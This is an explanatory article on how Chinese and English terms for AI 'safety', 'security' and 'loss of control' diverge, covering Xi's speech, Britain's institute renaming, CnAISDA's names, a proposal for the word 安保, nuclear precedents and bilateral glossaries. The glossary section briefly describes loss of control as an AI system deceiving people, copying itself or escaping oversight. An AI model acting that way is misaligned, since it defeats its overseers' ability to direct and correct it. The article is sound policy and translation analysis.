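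The date of the next meeting also differed between languages. The White House said the dialogue would meet "by November". Sputnik's Chinese version has 11月前, "before November", while China Central Television said it would meet in November.

### Motive

始终处于人类控制之下 ("always under human control") is clearer than *anquan*. It doesn't naturally describe censorship, since a chatbot that gives a forbidden answer is usually still under human control. Its English translations also vary little, for example between "is" and "remains". 失控 ("loss of control") is less clear on its own, because the reader has to infer what is out of control, but beside the longer phrase it most likely means AI systems that people can no longer direct.

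The word 人类 ("human") does not specify which humans are in control. Since 2021, the phrase has applied in turn to users, developers and governments. Arcesati reads an essay published in the Party's main theory journal the day before Xi's speech as a sign that the Party may want human control to also include preserving people's own judgement and power in an age of AI. In that broader sense, a society would lose human control if everyone let an AI system do their thinking, even if the system followed their instructions.

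Specialists who agree on what Xi said disagree about why he said it. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, also writing for DigiChina, noted that leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks, but Xi gave it a prominent place in July. He had also discussed AI safety at length at a national science conference a few days earlier. Lu connects the change with the progress of Chinese models. When they were far behind, officials could treat the dangers of the most advanced AI as remote. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, those dangers are more immediate, but China also has a better chance to lead international rule-making, which requires showing that it shares other countries' worries. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic.

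Xi's speech is consistent with either view, since a government would have had good reason to include the warning about loss of control whether it was frightened or only wanted to look responsible. The warning came with 5,000 training places for developing countries and a new international AI organisation based in Shanghai.

China's next steps may not settle the question. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expects stricter rules and more testing of models before release, which would at least show that the speech had consequences. Arcesati points to media reports that China might restrict foreign access to its open-source models. Officials might do that because they fear a powerful model could escape human control, or simply because they do not want to give valuable technology away.

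## The names of AI safety institutes and a proposed Chinese word for security

On 14 February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The change is awkward to report in Chinese because both names translate naturally as 人工智能安全研究所, so a literal translation would give the same name before and after. A few days earlier in Paris, China had launched a counterpart to the British institute, whose Chinese and English names don't match each other.

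### Britain's AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference. According to the UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name would reflect the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

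All of these examples involve people who mean harm, so "security" fits them if intent distinguishes it from "safety". But "safety" had fitted them too, since the *International AI Safety Report*, which Britain set up, counts malicious misuse as a safety matter. The report kept "safety" in its title the following year.

Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. In a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body. He ended by warning that future risks may come "from the models themselves" and not only from people who misuse them. In a written statement to Parliament the same day, he said the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had. Loss of control therefore stayed on the institute's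 agenda, although its name no longer suggests this to most English readers.

Outsiders disagreed about what had changed. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* treated the new name as a change of strategy. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* (2025) pointed to the institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning towards military and national security uses of AI. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a policy database, describes a broader mandate that covers both safety and security. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* probably encouraged the view that ministers had lost interest in catastrophic risks. Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists"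 in the speech, though he also called for mitigating AI's risks.

The institute's current mission statement, on the UK government's *AI Security Institute* page, is about understanding "the risks posed by advanced AI". It doesn't use "safety" or "security" except in the institute's name.

A Chinese writer can report the institute's renaming by leaving the key words in English. Zhao, the Wuhan University computer scientist who wants a separate Chinese word for "security", does this in the opening paragraph of the proposal. Zhao gives both names in English and explains that the main noun changed 从 safety 变成了 security ("from safety to security").

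Zhao presents the renaming as a vivid sign that the two words are not interchangeable in English. The renaming shows that British ministers thought the words would make different impressions, but it is weaker evidence that the work changed, since Kyle said it would stay the same. Someone who knew the institute only as 人工智能安全研究所 would have missed the politics of the change but still had a fair idea of what the institute did.

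The American institute was also renamed, becoming the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The new name contains neither "safety" nor "security", so a Chinese translator can easily convey the change.

### A research network or an association

CnAISDA, the Chinese body launched in Paris, later reissued the 17 companies' safety pledge. Its Chinese name is 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, literally the "China AI Development and Safety/Security Research Network". Its English name, the China AI Safety and Development Association, puts "safety" before "development", replaces "network" with "association", and omits "research".

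An earlier English version of the name was more literal. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that Zeng Yi, a scientist involved in building the body, had shown a slide at the United Nations in September 2024 that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". By the launch, safety came before development in the name. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who promoted the new body in an English-language newspaper, also put safety first but still called it a "Network".

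Singer and colleagues cite no official reason for the differences but offer their own guesses. The order may be meant to emphasise safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home, where the Party's usual formula also names development before *anquan* (安全). "Association" may be there to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of similar bodies from other countries.

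A statement that CnAISDA shared at its launch supports the first guess. Singer and colleagues reprint it in Chinese and English, and the two versions differ in several places.

| Chinese | CnAISDA's English | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 人工智能发展和安全治理 | "AI safety and governance" | The Chinese also mentions development |
| 安全研究所、安全研究网络 | "AI safety institutes and associations" | The second Chinese term means "safety/security research networks" |
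| 进行预警 | "set early warning thresholds" | The Chinese asks for early warning, without thresholds |
| 国际人工智能安全技术研究合作网络 | "international AI security research networks" | *Anquan* becomes "security", and 网络 stays "networks" |

In the first row, countries are willing to cooperate on development as well as *anquan* in the Chinese version, but only on safety and governance in the English version. In the second row, the translators also used "associations" for foreign bodies, so the word was not specific to CnAISDA's name.

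The third row weakens the parallel that a ChinaTalk contributor saw between Xi's April 2025 remarks and the thresholds in papers from the Paris launch. The Chinese sentence in this statement does not mention thresholds, so its wording is closer to the stock phrase about early warning. It does mention AI systems that could bring 灾难性或生存性风险, "catastrophic or existential risks", so the translation did not introduce that concern.

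Western specialists have generally treated CnAISDA as China's AI safety institute, which is how its own representatives described it. Singer and colleagues accept the comparison but point out that the British institute tests models, while CnAISDA mainly represents China abroad. In June 2025 it appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and its website was only in English. "Association" was therefore arguably more accurate than "research network".

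The word "development" also matters, because one member is a centre for industrial development under the industry ministry, with little record in AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that the centre may be there to balance the members who care most about safety. They think those members are sincerely worried about catastrophe, and that the government gives its support mostly because it wants a place in international discussions. Either name alone conveys only part of this.

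### Zhao's proposal

Zhao's May 2026 proposal would let Chinese writers express the British change directly. It keeps *anquan* for "safety" and translates "security" as 安保 (*anbao*). To name a property of a system, Zhao adds the suffix 性, which works rather like "-ness" in English.

| English | Usual Chinese | Zhao's Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| safety | 安全 | 安全, 安全性 |
| security | 安全 | 安保, 安保性 |
| functional safety | 功能安全 | 功能安全 |
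| cybersecurity | 网络安全 | 网络安保 |
| data security | 数据安全 | 数据安保 |
| AI safety | 人工智能安全 | 人工智能安全 |
| AI security | 人工智能安全 | 人工智能安保 |

With these terms, Britain's 人工智能安全研究所 would have become the 人工智能安保研究所.

Zhao wants to keep existing official titles. An author who cites a national standard on 网络安全 should copy its title exactly, and can add a note that the paper calls the field 网络安保. Zhao proposes the new terms for research papers, textbooks, course outlines and engineering documents. Their authors should put the English word in brackets at first use, and should not use 安全 alone in the title of a paper about attacks or access control. Writers for the general public may go on using 网络安全.

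Zhao considered other words for "security". 安防 is too narrow to cover cryptography or the protection of a model's weights, because it makes Chinese speakers think of burglar alarms, cameras and door locks. 保密性 covers only confidentiality. 安全防护 ("safety/security protection") conveys the idea but is too clumsy to build other terms from. *Anbao* is already part of the Chinese term for "security treaty", and China's embassy in Peru uses it for an arrangement with the Peruvian police to protect Chinese staff and projects.

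The need for a second word is clearest in sentences about how safety and security affect each other. Engineers who work on "security-informed safety" have a slogan, "if it is not secure, it is not safe". With one word for both ideas, this becomes "if it is not *anquan*, it is not *anquan*". Zhao gives the similar example of "safety-security co-assurance", the practice of checking the two properties separately and then comparing the results. Its literal Chinese translation begins 安全-安全, which Zhao would change to 安全-安保.

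### A car with a malicious update

Zhao's main example is a self-driving car with a "safety case", a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough to use. The company claims in its safety case that the car has a safeguard for every dangerous situation the engineers have identified.

The car receives software updates wirelessly and checks each one's digital signature to confirm that it is genuine. An attacker bypasses this check and installs an update that changes a threshold in the car's perception software. The car might then ignore a faint shape it would previously have treated as a pedestrian. The attack is a security problem, but it defeats the company's claim about safety. Specialists call such a reason for doubting an argument a "defeater".

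Zhao is concerned that the case's reviewers may never think of this defeater. If the Chinese documents describe everything as 安全问题 ("*anquan* problems"), the reviewers may ask only whether the company has analysed enough hazards. They may not ask who might attack the car and how, whether the signature check works, or how the company controls its software suppliers. They could still ask these questions, but the word would make them easier to overlook.

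The attack is plausible, but it is less clear that the vocabulary would cause the oversight, since Zhao gives no case of a real review that failed in this way. Cars are also one of the fields where Chinese is least ambiguous. Functional safety (功能安全) and information security (信息安全) have separate standards, so a reviewer already has an ordinary term for each. The example would work better with a general-purpose AI model, where 人工智能安全 may be the only heading in the document.

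English-speaking engineers have both words and still run into the same difficulty. Zhao cites Johnson and Kelly's finding that safety and security specialists differ in their processes, information, language and professional outlook. Zhao also cites British government guidance that a safety case is incomplete if it ignores security, a reminder engineers would probably not need if having two words were enough. Having two words can even make it easier to leave one subject out, as the US National Science Foundation did in its programme on safe learning systems.

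### Objections to *anbao*

Zhao regards established usage as the strongest objection to *anbao*. 网络安全 and 数据安全 are in the names of laws, standards, university subjects and professional qualifications. Zhao replies that new papers and courses can start using the new terms without changing any of these names, and that the old usage will do more harm the longer it spreads through databases and review forms. Zhao adds that people will stop using *anbao* if it doesn't help.

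This answer is good enough for researchers, who can define terms as they like. It is much less useful to foreigners trying to find out what Chinese officials fear, because Zhao doesn't propose changing the wording of laws and standards, and Party documents would presumably keep theirs too. The new usage could also confuse translators, because 安全 would mean "safety" in papers that follow Zhao but could mean either "safety" or "security" in others. Zhao's rule of putting the English word in brackets solves this problem, but it would work just as well without *anbao*.

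Another objection is that *anbao* doesn't sound like a computing term. Zhao answers that "firewall", "sandbox" and "cloud" also came from outside computing, and that a word with public associations reminds engineers that security is about protecting people and institutions as well as code. The first point is right, since people get used to new terms quickly. But *anbao* also suggests guards at a gate or a concert, and Zhao rejects 安防 for a similar reason.

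Zhao also answers other critics, who may say that safety and security overlap too much to separate, by pointing out that causes, symptoms and treatments are connected too, and doctors still need a word for each. The car example supports this reply, because explaining how a security failure becomes a safety failure requires two terms. However, some Chinese specialists do not want to divide the subject. *Construction and prospect on the new disciplines by the symbiosis* (Wu, Wang and Shi, 2026) treats "security and safety" as one field with one abbreviation, SS.

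*Anbao* would not settle the cases that have misled Western readers most. Zhao's glossary has no entry for content security (内容安全), so it is unclear whether a chatbot's forbidden answer about Taiwan falls under *anquan* or *anbao*. The glossary lists resistance to misuse under AI security, so a terrorist's request for help with a pathogen would probably count as *anbao*. A translator who rendered *anbao* as "security" there would agree with Kyle but not with Concordia AI, which counts misuse under safety. The Chinese would be clearer, but an English reader searching for "AI safety" would still miss the passage.

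### Nuclear and aviation terms

Nuclear engineers had to separate safety from security long before AI researchers did. Nuclear safety means preventing accidents, such as a reactor meltdown, and nuclear security means keeping thieves and saboteurs away from nuclear material. Chinese specialists can use 核安全 (*he anquan*) for the first and 核安保 (*he anbao*) for the second. This pair is a closer precedent for Zhao's proposal than a security treaty or an embassy in Peru. Aviation seems to have a similar pair, with 航空安全 for preventing accidents and 航空安保 for protecting against hijackers and bombs.

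Chinese leaders have nevertheless kept using the broader term. A Chinese language-learning column teaches 核安全 as "nuclear safety" and illustrates it with a speech Xi gave at the 2014 Nuclear Security Summit (核安全峰会) in The Hague. In the column's short passage from the speech, "nuclear safety measures", "comprehensive security checks" and "effective safeguards" all translate Chinese phrases that contain 安全. "Safeguards" could puzzle a nuclear specialist, because the word normally means inspections to check that a country isn't diverting material to weapons. The government also used 核安全 in the title of a 2019 white paper, and the column translates that title as "Nuclear Safety in China".

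A narrower word didn't replace 核安全 in speeches and white papers, so *anbao* is unlikely to replace *anquan* in official statements about AI. *Anbao* could still become common among engineers.

Spanish, like Chinese, has one word for both safety and security, *seguridad*. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency in Vienna, adds adjectives to it, much like putting a modifier in front of *anquan*. The Spanish title of its safety and security glossary refers to *seguridad nuclear tecnológica y física*, or "technological and physical" nuclear *seguridad*. Japanese borrowed the English word "security". JNMCC, Japan's nuclear material control centre, lists nuclear security as 核セキュリティ, in which everything after the first character spells out "security" by sound.

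China and the United States have also long worked together on nuclear vocabulary. The National Academies' *English-Chinese, Chinese-English Nuclear Security Glossary* (2008) contains about 1,000 terms and grew out of 20 years of discussions between scientists from the two countries. According to the National Academies, it led to an official glossary that the United States, China, France, Russia and Britain presented in 2015. The five governments then revised that glossary by consensus over several years. The new edition, P5 (2022), has a chapter called "Nuclear Safety and Security".

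New terms are still appearing. Zhu (2025), in *A Preliminary Discussion of Chinese Translations of "Nuclear Failsafe"*, examines the Chinese wording of a proposal for preventing unauthorised or mistaken use of nuclear weapons.

### What the AI glossaries define

No AI glossary is as official as the five governments' nuclear glossary. The nearest equivalents come from an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have held since 2019. In August 2024 each published a list of definitions: Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) and Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024).

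Each side wrote its own definitions to show the other what it meant. China Daily called the result a "shared glossary", which suggests more agreement than there was. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua participant, told the newspaper that another purpose was to understand "why we define things differently".

The work continued on 13 and 14 February 2025 in Munich, where Kyle was also announcing the new British name. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the two sides proposed 20 AI risk terms and each defined nine of them. Definitions of "loss of control" followed around the end of the year, and the Chinese one appears in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025).

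| Term | American definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability | People can understand, regulate and manage a system's decisions and output | People can direct, supervise, suspend or terminate what a system does, and bear final responsibility |
| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed decisions about using a weapon, know enough to act lawfully, and have proper training and a tested weapon | People confirm critical steps, such as the choice of target and the strike |
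| Loss of control | People cannot direct or oversee a system, for example because it deceives them or copies itself | A system does not pursue the goals people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |

The Chinese entry on controllability lists "human control" as another name for the same idea, so in this dialogue, at least, *kekong* (可控, "controllable") does not mean freedom from foreign suppliers.

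The definitions of loss of control are similar, but the Chinese one is broader. A delivery robot that goes to the wrong house is not pursuing the intended goal, so it would satisfy the first half of the Chinese definition even if anyone could switch it off. The Chinese experts noted that Chinese literature had no established definition of 失控 (*shikong*, "loss of control") for AI, so they began with the general meaning of the word. They also suggested borrowing legal tests for whether a state controls an armed group. Under one test, the state must organise or plan the group's military actions as well as support it. Under a stricter test, it must have directly ordered a particular act.

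Below their definition, the Chinese experts also quote the TC260 framework's warning about "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. This use of the term fits neither half of their definition, so the glossary keeps the framework's double meaning.

The glossary's American experts define an existential risk as one that would permanently harm at least 20 percent of the world's population, or make at least half of its infrastructure or livable environment immediately unusable. Most English-speaking AI researchers use "existential" for human extinction or something comparably final. A Chinese official who learned the term from this glossary could reasonably apply it to a much smaller disaster.

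Neither side's published list has an entry for "safety" or "security". The 2024 Chinese list uses *anquan*, which its English version translates as both "safely" and "secure". One entry says that people should use acceptable autonomous weapons "safely, credibly, reliably, and controllably" (安全、可信、可靠、可控 in the Chinese edition). Another quotes the English version of a Chinese government paper, which says such weapons should be "secure, reliable, manageable". "Manageable" presumably translates 可控 (*kekong*), which is "controllably" in the first entry.

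By June 2026 the dialogue had met 14 times, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), and the two presidents had agreed to start official talks on AI. Before those talks, the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) called for a way to define "urgent safety concerns". Officials could take a working definition of loss of control from the unofficial glossaries, but they would still have to explain to each other what they meant by "safety".
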